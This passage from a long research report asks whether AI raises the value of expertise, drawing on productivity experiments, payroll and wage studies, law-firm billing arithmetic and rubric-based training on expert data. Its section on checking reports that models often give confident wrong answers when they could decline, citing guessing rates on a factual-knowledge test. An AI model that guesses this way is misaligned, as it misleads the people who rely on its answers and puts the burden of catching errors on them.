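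The task was designed to need no knowledge of any particular field or firm, so the result is evidence about general education, not domain expertise. It suggests that AI can make up for weak general skills, such as organising an argument and writing it down.

Skill with the model may also matter more than knowledge of the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with ordinary materials. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, and at filtering and checking them, predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little, and some did worse. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject reduced the differences in results. The participants stood in for people early in their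 careers, so the experiment is probably weak evidence about someone with twenty years in a field.

### Agents and longer jobs

In Anthropic's Claude Code study, the more a user seemed to know about the task, the more often the session succeeded. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A user could be an expert without being a programmer. For example, an accountant might never have used Python but know exactly which reconciliation rules the program must apply. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as software passing its tests.

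| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, estimated value and month. The biggest gain is from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit and deep mastery adds only a little more. A typical expert's prompt also led Claude to take 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

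The study doesn't measure how the same people would have done without Claude, so it can't show who gained more. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time at something previously impossible for them may have gained more than an expert who could have done the job by hand. The expertise ratings also aren't independent of the results. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for some other reason could make the user look like a novice. It also considered what the user asked it to verify, and people who ask for tests are more likely to end up with the evidence that verified success requires. Partial success, a looser measure, is less affected by that second problem and still shows a gap. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to welcome the finding that its customers' knowledge makes its product more useful.

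*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is a much smaller study, in which 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a realistic data analysis with an agent. In this study, expertise mattered more for whether the result was valid and the person could defend it than for whether it looked finished. Experts broke the plan into steps, steered the agent and questioned its output, while novices tended to paste and accept what came back.

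AI slowed experienced programmers down in a randomized experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers worked on software projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed on each of 246 tasks. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

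METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks with AI now took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had returned from the first study, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they left out jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

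Neither METR study included novices, so neither can show whether AI helps novices or experts more. They do suggest that AI's effect on experts can go from negative to positive within a year as the tools improve. Studies that compared programmers with different levels of experience reached conflicting results. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and by more for the less experienced. Daniotti and colleagues used data on more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among the experienced ones, with little sign of any for beginners.

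Skill with agents is separate from domain expertise. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day study of robotics developers in industry, in which an agent didn't help them complete more tasks, work faster or produce better functionality. The researchers thought the developers' inexperience with agents was a major reason, and the agent's disadvantage in code quality did shrink from the first day to the second. PPC Land reports that in a million Claude conversations from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same type of task. Some of that difference may come from learning, and some may exist because people who got poor results stopped using Claude before six months.

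The early evidence of levelling came from customer service, where agents have since changed the worker's job. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online shop Taobao with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. About half of the workers supervised an agent that handled some standard requests, and they took over when it failed. Chats became shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to those the agent was allowed to handle. The workers could rescue a chat when the agent couldn't solve a problem, but they were much less successful, and put in less effort, when the customer was already angry. Their other chats benefited because the workers had more attention to spare. So part of a supervisor's skill is stepping in early enough, which workers didn't need to do when they handled every chat themselves.

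### Old models, short tasks and uncounted mistakes

Research takes so long to publish that its date says little about the models involved.

| Study | When the data comes from | The work | What it suggests about skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | August 2024 | Chats averaging under eight minutes | Not compared |
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Tasks in mature software projects | Experts slowed down |
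| Cruces and colleagues | September to November 2025 | One task of about 20 minutes | Levelling |
| METR | From August 2025 | Tasks in 143 software projects | Experts probably sped up |
| Anthropic | October 2025 to April 2026 | Sessions of about four exchanges | Experts succeed more often |

None of these studies used the models that went on sale in the autumn of 2026. Better models might make expertise matter less, by doing short jobs so well that the user's skill makes no difference, or matter more, by taking on longer jobs in which the user has more to steer.

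AI is more likely to level differences in skill on short tasks. In the Argentine experiment, people who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even if they put in little effort. That works when one answer can complete the whole job. A valuation takes many steps, and somebody has to notice a mistaken assumption in the second step because it will affect everything after it. In its January 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

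Studies can also count output without measuring its quality. A programmer can submit the same change in five pieces or write twice as much code to do the same thing, so the number of changes or lines of code can rise without any more work getting done. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic roughly halved its estimate of AI's effect on productivity once it accounted for the tasks Claude fails at.

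Accounting for quality can also change who seems to have gained. Suppose 10% of the trainee's reports had a serious mistake before AI, and 30% do now because the trainee accepts drafts that look finished. The adviser's rate stays at 5%. The trainee's output of reports without a serious mistake rises from 1.44 a week to 2.8, and the adviser's from 3.8 to 9.5. The adviser used to produce 2.6 times as many of these reports as the trainee, and now produces 3.4 times as many. A researcher who counted all reports would find no change in the adviser's lead, as in the table of hours.

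### Tools built by people who don't program

If knowledge of a field matters more than knowledge of code, people with no programming background should be able to build their own software, and some do. Fortune (2026) reported that such users had used Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. These are mostly household jobs, while Anthropic's illustrations are closer to professional work, such as a lawyer building a program to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts.

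The totals are more persuasive than the anecdotes. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers were slightly ahead of it, though they may be more likely to tell Claude that it has done well, which counts as evidence of success. According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers using its coding agent, Codex, through an organisation had risen 189-fold since August 2025, though it was probably very small to begin with.

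These cases can't show how often people fail, because hardly anyone publicises a tool that didn't work. They also can't show whether a tool keeps working. Anthropic can see that a session ended with a program that passed its tests, but not whether anybody used the program afterwards. The program may have a security hole that its owner can't recognise, or give wrong results when the tax rules change.

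A tool that works may still not be worth the time it took to build. If an accountant spends 30 hours building and repairing a program that saves two hours a month, recovering that time takes 15 months. To attribute the success to the accountant's expertise, a researcher would also have to give the same agent and job to someone who doesn't know accounting.

### Why somebody still has to check

Models often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it counts the share the model answered wrongly rather than declined. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (late October), it reported 50%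 for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100. If it guessed at Astra's rate on the rest, it would also give 12 wrong answers, so about one in eight of its answers would be wrong. At Argon's rate, about one in 81 would be wrong. The guessing rate isn't enough to choose a model, because models also differ in how much they know. A model that knew 95 answers and guessed at Astra's rate would make three mistakes, about as many as one that knew 70 and guessed at Carbon's rate. A model that can look things up in the client's files should also have less need to guess.

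A model's wrong guess reads just like a correct answer. The adviser has seen thirty bakery leases, so she may notice when a model makes up the usual price of one. The trainee might not know which figures to doubt and would have to look up all of them. So an expert's judgement is more useful the more a model guesses, and a model that reliably answered "I don't know" instead of guessing would help the trainee more than the adviser.

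Checking a model's work is hard, even for experts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with developers who use agents. They understood the agent's code less well than if they had written it themselves, and were slower to review it. When they asked the agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Some admitted to letting the agent work with few restrictions and checking its work less closely.

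*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that agents can now find defects more cheaply than people can and that human review of code is redundant. It claims that compulsory review gives an appearance of safety while work piles up waiting for reviewers. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers some support. It compared code from five agents with code written by people in popular software projects, and found that the agents' code contained security weaknesses no more often and needed no more later repair per line. But the agents differed widely. The odds that a project would later undo a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 1.3 times the baseline for the worst.

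That evidence comes from code that people had asked for, perhaps often in small, well-defined pieces, and a computer can run tests on code. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives the lack of clear ways to verify a result as one reason agents spread more slowly in other office work. A valuation, for example, can't be tested this way, and the client may not find out for years whether it was right.

People also have limited attention for checking what models produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions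 waiting for a person, though this may exaggerate the shortage of attention because agents can also wait while their users sleep. Anthropic's managers have responded by looking for autonomy and judgement when they hire, and putting relatively less weight on technical expertise. At that company at least, expertise in deciding and checking is becoming more valuable, and knowing how to carry out the work is becoming less so.

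### When the organisation is the limit

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most organisations have more intelligence available than they can use. These organisations lack redesigned work, private data, the authority to change things and the ability to overcome resistance. A model six months newer adds little by comparison.

Every decision a tax authority makes against a taxpayer must stand up on appeal. Suppose ten officers can each write 20 legally sound decisions a month, and software flags far more than 200 returns. If 70% of the flagged returns are fraudulent, the authority wins 140 cases a month. With a better model that raised the share to 80%, it would win 160. With the old model, it would win 210 if it reorganised the work so that each officer could write 30 decisions.

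The conclusion changes if the better model can also draft the legal justification, because upgrading might then get each officer to 30. So the organisation is the limit only while the model can't speed up the slowest step.

Their other example is the digitisation of American hospital records, on which the government spent $27 billion under the 2009 HITECH Act. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day on records and about a quarter with patients. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that hospitals had the technology but didn't know how to use it. The example does show that buying a system doesn't necessarily save time. But without a figure for how long doctors spent on paper records, it can't show how much of the burden came from the new systems. Those systems also needed doctors to enter the information, whereas a model that writes up consultation notes might remove some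 of that work without any reorganisation.

Surveys of users mostly support the argument. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the sample doesn't represent the economy. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, likewise concludes that an agent's value depends on whether an organisation can redesign its work and how it reviews that work. Companies that sell models have a reason to favour this explanation, because it makes customers responsible for disappointing results.

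OpenAI's business customers differ widely in how much they use the same models. In June 2026, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI admits that tokens are an imperfect measure of value. Because the top tenth is made up of whichever firms used the most that month, a gap is inevitable, and only its growth is informative.

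*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines which firms buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Among American public companies, the buyers had median revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the rest. The buyers had also typically spent more per employee on administration, sales and research in earlier years, which Chatterji and colleagues take as a sign of organisational ability. The researchers warn that AI could widen the differences between firms even if every firm can buy the same model.

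The study doesn't show that using AI more makes a firm richer. Revenue per employee had no meaningful link with tokens per employee. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the revenue figures date from before the firms started using ChatGPT, so they couldn't have shown an effect anyway. Three of the study's five authors work for OpenAI, which paid the other two.

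Chatterji and colleagues also found that workers early in their careers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. OpenAI suggests that younger staff may have a comparative advantage in using AI. Younger staff may also need more help, or do more of the writing that people use ChatGPT for. This pattern would fit with AI narrowing the gap between junior and senior staff, but only a comparison of their results could confirm it.

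Some evidence suggests that the models themselves are still the limit in places. At Taobao in 2024, fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for the agent. METR's programmers did much the same work on their own projects throughout, but probably went from losing time to saving it as their tools improved. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, which is probably too fast for reorganisation alone to explain. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI has transformed coding, but say that coding is a small part of the economy. The change may be spreading beyond engineers, though. Between February and June, the number of people in legal departments who used Codex each week rose 108-fold, compared with five-fold for engineers.

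Where the organisation really is the limit, the gain may go to whoever has the authority to change how the work is done. In a hospital or a tax office, that is rarely the person who knows the most about the work. The adviser is self-employed, so she can reorganise her own work right away.

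## Checking whether experts are paid more

The adviser can keep the hours that a model saves her, at least until her clients ask for a lower price, but an employee usually can't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 85% of people in Denmark who used AI chatbots at work in late 2024 said they spent the time saved on other parts of the job. Their employers got more work out of them. Whether their pay rises depends on how hard they are to replace, and a model can make them harder or easier to replace.

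### Easy tasks and hard tasks

*Expertise*, by the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), has the best-developed theory of this. It assumes that a job is a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do, because splitting them up is awkward. For example, it is hard to delegate an expenses claim when only the traveller knows why she spent the money. It also assumes that someone who can do the hard tasks in a job can do the easy ones, but the reverse isn't true.

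If a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, workers spend more of the day on the hard ones. Fewer people can do the remaining work, so the job pays more and employs fewer people. If the machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so the job pays less and employs more people.

Suppose employers pay $12 an hour for work that anybody can do and $20 for work that needs training. Two clerks each spend five hours a day on simple work and three on trained work, so both earn an average of $15 an hour. Software takes over four of the first clerk's simple hours, and she fills them with trained work. Her work is now worth an average of $19 an hour. Different software takes over the second clerk's trained work, and anybody can do the rest of his job, so his work is now worth $12 an hour.

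Something like this happened to two American occupations between 1980 and 2018 (pay is per hour, after inflation):

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping, filing, arithmetic | Tracking stock, working out prices |
| Work that remained | Reconciling accounts, solving problems | Counting, weighing, shelving |
| Average pay | $13.07 → $18.17 | $14.30 → $12.43 |
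| Number of workers | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | 0.54 million → 1.48 million |

If hours per worker stayed about the same, accounting clerks as a group earned roughly 5% less in 2018 than in 1980, even though their pay rose, because there were half a million fewer of them. Inventory clerks as a group earned about 2.4 times as much, even though their pay fell. So a profession can become better paid while its members, counting those who had to leave, earn less in total.

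Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations. They compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had been dropped or added. They scored the expertise in each task by how rare the words in its description were and how strongly those words pointed to one field. When the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%. Occupations that gained tasks also tended to employ more people at higher pay.

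The score is probably too low for difficult skills that can be described in plain words, such as calming a frightened patient. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible explanation for why accounting clerks became scarcer, that software made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer. The difference matters to a worker who hopes that more difficult work will protect her job.

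### What the theory predicts for AI

The same task can be easy in one job and require expertise in another. Drafting is the easy part of an adviser's work but most of what her trainee can offer, so a model that drafts well should raise the adviser's pay and lower the trainee's.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the theory to medicine and software. They expect that if AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners could earn more by taking on work that only doctors do now. This depends on licensing rules, which often stop nurse practitioners from doing that work and which doctors' associations will probably defend. In software, they expect senior engineers to gain as AI takes over routine code. They predict lower pay for junior engineers but possibly more jobs, because people without deep technical skills could enter the field.

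So far, only modest evidence on pay supports these forecasts. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found that wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The forecast for junior engineers looks wrong so far.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

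Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. They followed employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

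Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers originally in the most exposed jobs, there are now 89, but there would have been 110 if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this gap as a 19% shortfall, up from 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of 13% and 16% from a different method, so comparing those with the 19% would misstate the growth in the shortfall.

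Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The shortfall among young workers came from less hiring, and those who already had exposed jobs were no more likely to lose them than before.

Pay hardly changed. Young workers' base pay followed similar trends in exposed and less exposed jobs, and for a while pay grew somewhat faster for the youngest software developers than for older ones. Autor and Thompson predicted lower pay and perhaps more jobs for junior engineers, who instead got fewer jobs at about the same pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposite effects on pay may have cancelled out, or that wages adjust slowly. Their data leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

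The effect seems to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the model from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about ten percentage points less. Employment of people over 40 grew slightly more in occupations where working with the model was more common.

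Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The forecasts that Humlum and Vestergaard quote differ much more than the measurements do. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

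### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could explain why young programmers struggled to find work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared young workers' employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the least exposed fifth. They found a difference of 17.9 percentage points and checked whether other factors could explain it.

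- Allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates changed the difference to 17.8 points.
- Leaving out computer occupations barely changed it, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller.
- Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved it, to 9.1 points. In a second sample, which starts in 2021, it fell from 19.3 to 5.9, too small to distinguish from zero.

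The last result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

Over-hiring explains some of the fall, but probably less than half. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came afterward, and the decline continued for more than three years.

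The size of the national effect is uncertain. The firms in the payroll sample are larger than average, and all survived the whole period. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, with a margin of error that included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and thought it had raised total unemployment only slightly.

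### People who use AI, and people who could

An exposure score measures what a model could do in an occupation, not whether workers use one, so two accountants have the same score even if only one of them uses chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard instead asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers and software developers, whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

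Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the gap was about the same before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's pay had changed since then, a method called difference-in-differences. The change was about the same for both groups, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Pay rose no more for daily users, or for people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day, than for the rest.

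Some users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot had written, but this hadn't raised their pay. Research by Autor and others, summarised in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, found that new kinds of work usually pay more because few people have the expertise. The Danish tasks may be too new, or too easy to learn, to count as that sort of work.

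Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But employment fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, including among young workers. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI was already replacing juniors, since we would expect larger losses where AI was used. The Danish and American results could both be right if firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they already used it. The difference may also be one of timing, since the Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before agents could finish long jobs, and the American gap has widened since.

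A comparison between users and non-users can't detect a fall in pay that affects both equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think a large fall of this kind is unlikely, because the 11 occupations' share of Denmark's total hours and earnings stayed at 20%.

Some Danish chatbot users may also have gained more than the average suggests. Users were more likely than others to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. It is unclear how much AI contributed, because people often change occupation to earn more. A better test would compare these users with people who changed occupation without using chatbots.

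### Pay for experience

The most direct evidence on whether employers now pay more for expertise comes from Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026. Davis used American wage estimates to calculate the experience premium in 205 occupations, which is the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds that of new entrants. The median premium was 40%. It was under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

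Exposure to AI had no overall relationship with wage growth after 2022, but the experience premium made a difference. The figures below show how wage growth differed, in percentage points a year, between occupations one standard deviation apart in exposure:

| Experience premium | Difference in wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 |
| Higher than in 90% of occupations | +0.20 |

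Davis's explanation is that AI can replace what people learn from books but not what they learn on the job. AI can do much of everyone's work in jobs where experience matters little, but in jobs where it matters a lot, AI replaces beginners and makes veterans more useful.

The pattern fits the theory, but the effect is tiny. For someone earning $100,000 in one of the high-premium occupations, 0.2 percentage points is $200 in the first year. The adviser in the example gains more than that from a single report if she can keep charging the same price.

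Averages for whole industries can show much larger gains that nobody has received. Davis reports that weekly pay in computer systems design rose by 16.7% after the autumn of 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment there fell by 5%. Suppose a firm has six senior engineers on $120,000 and four juniors on $60,000, an average of $96,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 9% to $105,000 without anyone getting a raise.

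Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this distortion by following people who stayed at the same firm. Their base pay, after inflation, grew more slowly in exposed jobs than in others, but starting pay for older new hires grew a little faster in exposed jobs. If AI is raising the value of experience, it may mainly benefit people who change employers.

### What happened in call centres

Call centres are a hard test for the idea that AI helps workers, because AI can already handle many of their conversations. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that global employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after more than a decade without such a fall. The decline began in rich countries.

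Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, also traced where workers in middle-income countries went when they changed jobs. About 11% went into technical support, customer success (helping business customers use a product well) or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Average pay for the whole group would not show these differences.

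In the Philippines, by contrast, the contact centre industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to the industry's association. In the Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan warns that such totals don't isolate the effect of AI, since employment might have grown faster without it. Philippine employment can also grow while global employment falls, if work is moving between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune in August that AI may be making labour easier to trade across borders by reducing language barriers. An American worker could then lose a job to a Filipino worker who uses AI, and the statistics wouldn't show whether AI or offshoring was the cause.

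### What clients pay

The American payroll records and the Danish registers cover employees, so they leave out self-employed experts such as the adviser. Fees are also harder to study than wages because most contracts are private. An adviser or a firm has to look at its own records, where the most obvious figures can be misleading.

Suppose the adviser used to sell 150 reports a year at $2,000 each, which took her 1,500 hours. Clients now expect some of the benefit of AI, so she charges $1,500 and sells 180. Each report takes four hours and $20 of tokens. Her hourly earnings have risen from $200 to $370, but her annual income has fallen from $300,000 to $266,400. She also has 780 more free hours a year. A survey of hourly rates would show her gain but miss the fall in her annual income, which would appear on her tax return. It would also miss the loss to a freelancer who still advertises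 $100 an hour but gets half as many bookings.

In a professional firm, the outcome depends heavily on how it bills. Partners own the firm, and much of their profit comes from charging clients more for junior staff than the juniors cost. Suppose each partner brings in $600,000, has $200,000 of overheads and employs four juniors. Each junior bills $225,000 and costs $120,000. Then AI halves the junior hours that the same work needs, so the partner keeps only two. (The table ignores the cost of the AI.)

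| Per partner | Clients pay | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,500,000 | $680,000 | $820,000 |
| AI, billing by the hour | $1,050,000 | $440,000 | $610,000 |
| AI, fixed fees unchanged | $1,500,000 | $440,000 | $1,060,000 |
| AI, fixed fees cut by 16% | $1,260,000 | $440,000 | $820,000 |

With hourly billing, the clients save $450,000 and the partner loses $210,000. With fixed fees, the partner keeps the whole saving until clients ask for a discount, and can cut fees by 16% before being worse off than at the start. A firm that bills by the hour therefore has a strong reason to switch to fixed fees, and its clients have an equally strong reason to prefer hourly bills or a large discount. If the partner kept all four juniors and found enough new clients to fill their time, profit would return to $820,000 even with hourly billing.

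Clients can bargain better when they know what the work now costs. Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%. This is only a forecast, but clients who have read it will probably expect a lower price when they renew their contracts.

Profit per partner, the figure firms most often use to compare themselves, is a poor measure of AI's effect. If four of a firm's twenty partners retire without being replaced and total profit stays the same, profit per partner rises by 25%. It also rises when a firm stops hiring juniors, although the firm may need those people as partners in ten years.

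### Where the next experts come from

Trainees in many professions learn by doing the routine work that AI now does best. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $70,000 a year and used to do $60,000 worth of drafting and checking, so that training her cost a net $10,000 a year. If a model now does $45,000 of that work for very little, the net cost rises to $55,000 a year, or $165,000 over three years. She can then take her skills to a rival that paid for none of her training, so each firm would prefer that others do the training.

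*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this problem. Each expert runs a project with several tasks. She gives machines the tasks they can do and hires one novice for each of the rest. If a project has ten tasks and machines can do two, she hires eight novices. If machines can do six, she hires four, so half as many people learn from her. A sufficiently skilled expert would use machines even if novices worked for nothing. Novices could in principle pay for their training by accepting lower wages, but wages in the model can't fall below zero.

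The shortage would benefit people who are already experts. If fewer people learn to value businesses over the next decade, the adviser will face less competition in the 2030s and can charge more. Some of the gain to today's experts would therefore come at the expense of their would-be clients and of people who never got the chance to become experts.

Autor and Thompson think the problem is solvable. Medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators already let beginners practise under supervision, and Autor and Thompson expect similar arrangements to spread if AI removes entry-level work in more professions. Davis also thinks employers can't leave beginners out for long and will have to rethink how beginners gain experience. Punongbayan wants firms in the Philippines to offer paid apprenticeships. But such training is expensive, and governments, trainees or a profession's firms,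 through a levy, would have to pay for it.

Nobody can yet measure the shortage, because the 23-year-olds whom firms didn't hire in 2026 would have become experienced advisers only in the mid-2030s. Their absence won't show up in figures on pay and fees until then.

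## Checking whether expertise can be copied into the model

If firms train fewer beginners, the adviser's knowledge will be scarcer in the 2030s, unless a model has learned it by then. A model could learn it even if she never shared it, because other advisers know most of the same things. Some sell what they know to companies that produce training data, and some write it down for their employers' AI agents. Model companies might also learn from records of their customers' work.

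### How a marking scheme trains a model

Model companies pay professionals to write tasks like the ones they do at work. Each task comes with the necessary files, often a good answer, and a rubric, which lists criteria that a piece of work either meets or doesn't. For a bakery valuation, one criterion might be that the report deducts a normal salary for the owner before calculating profit.

The training has three steps:

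1. The model attempts the task many times.
2. A second model marks each attempt against the rubric.
3. The training program adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to produce work like the attempts that scored well.

This is a form of reinforcement learning. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) explains how Surge AI, which sells expert training data, turns a rubric into a reward. The main part of the reward is the share of required points that an answer meets, so an answer that meets 28 out of 30 scores 0.93 and one that meets 15 scores 0.5. The model can therefore improve long before it gets a whole task right. Other rubrics weight the points. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, averages 150 points per task, each weighted from 1 for a nice extra to 10 for something critical.

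Writing these rubric points takes skill. One rubric required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the marking model marked down the words "his heart". Surge's experts therefore mark an answer by hand, check that the marking model agrees, then change the answer so that the verdict should change and check again.

Fairly small amounts of this data can improve a model considerably. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling. On tasks it hadn't seen, the share of points it met rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost matching a model about 60 times its size that lacked this training. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 tasks from Mercor, another seller of training data, nearly doubled the share of professional tasks that an open-weight model completed and tripled it in corporate law. Mercor (2026) reported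 that an open-weight model retrained on about 2,000 tasks came first in corporate law, ahead of models that cost far more to run.

Mercor sells the data and wrote the test, so a law firm might see less improvement than these results suggest. But Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) includes the full training script, so anyone with enough computing power can try the method.

The same test shows how fast models have improved at professional work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that would take an experienced professional one to two hours each. In January, the best model fully passed 24% of them on its first try. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84%. Mercor revised the test in September, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Models have also improved for reasons unrelated to expert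 data.

### The market for expert training data

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer.

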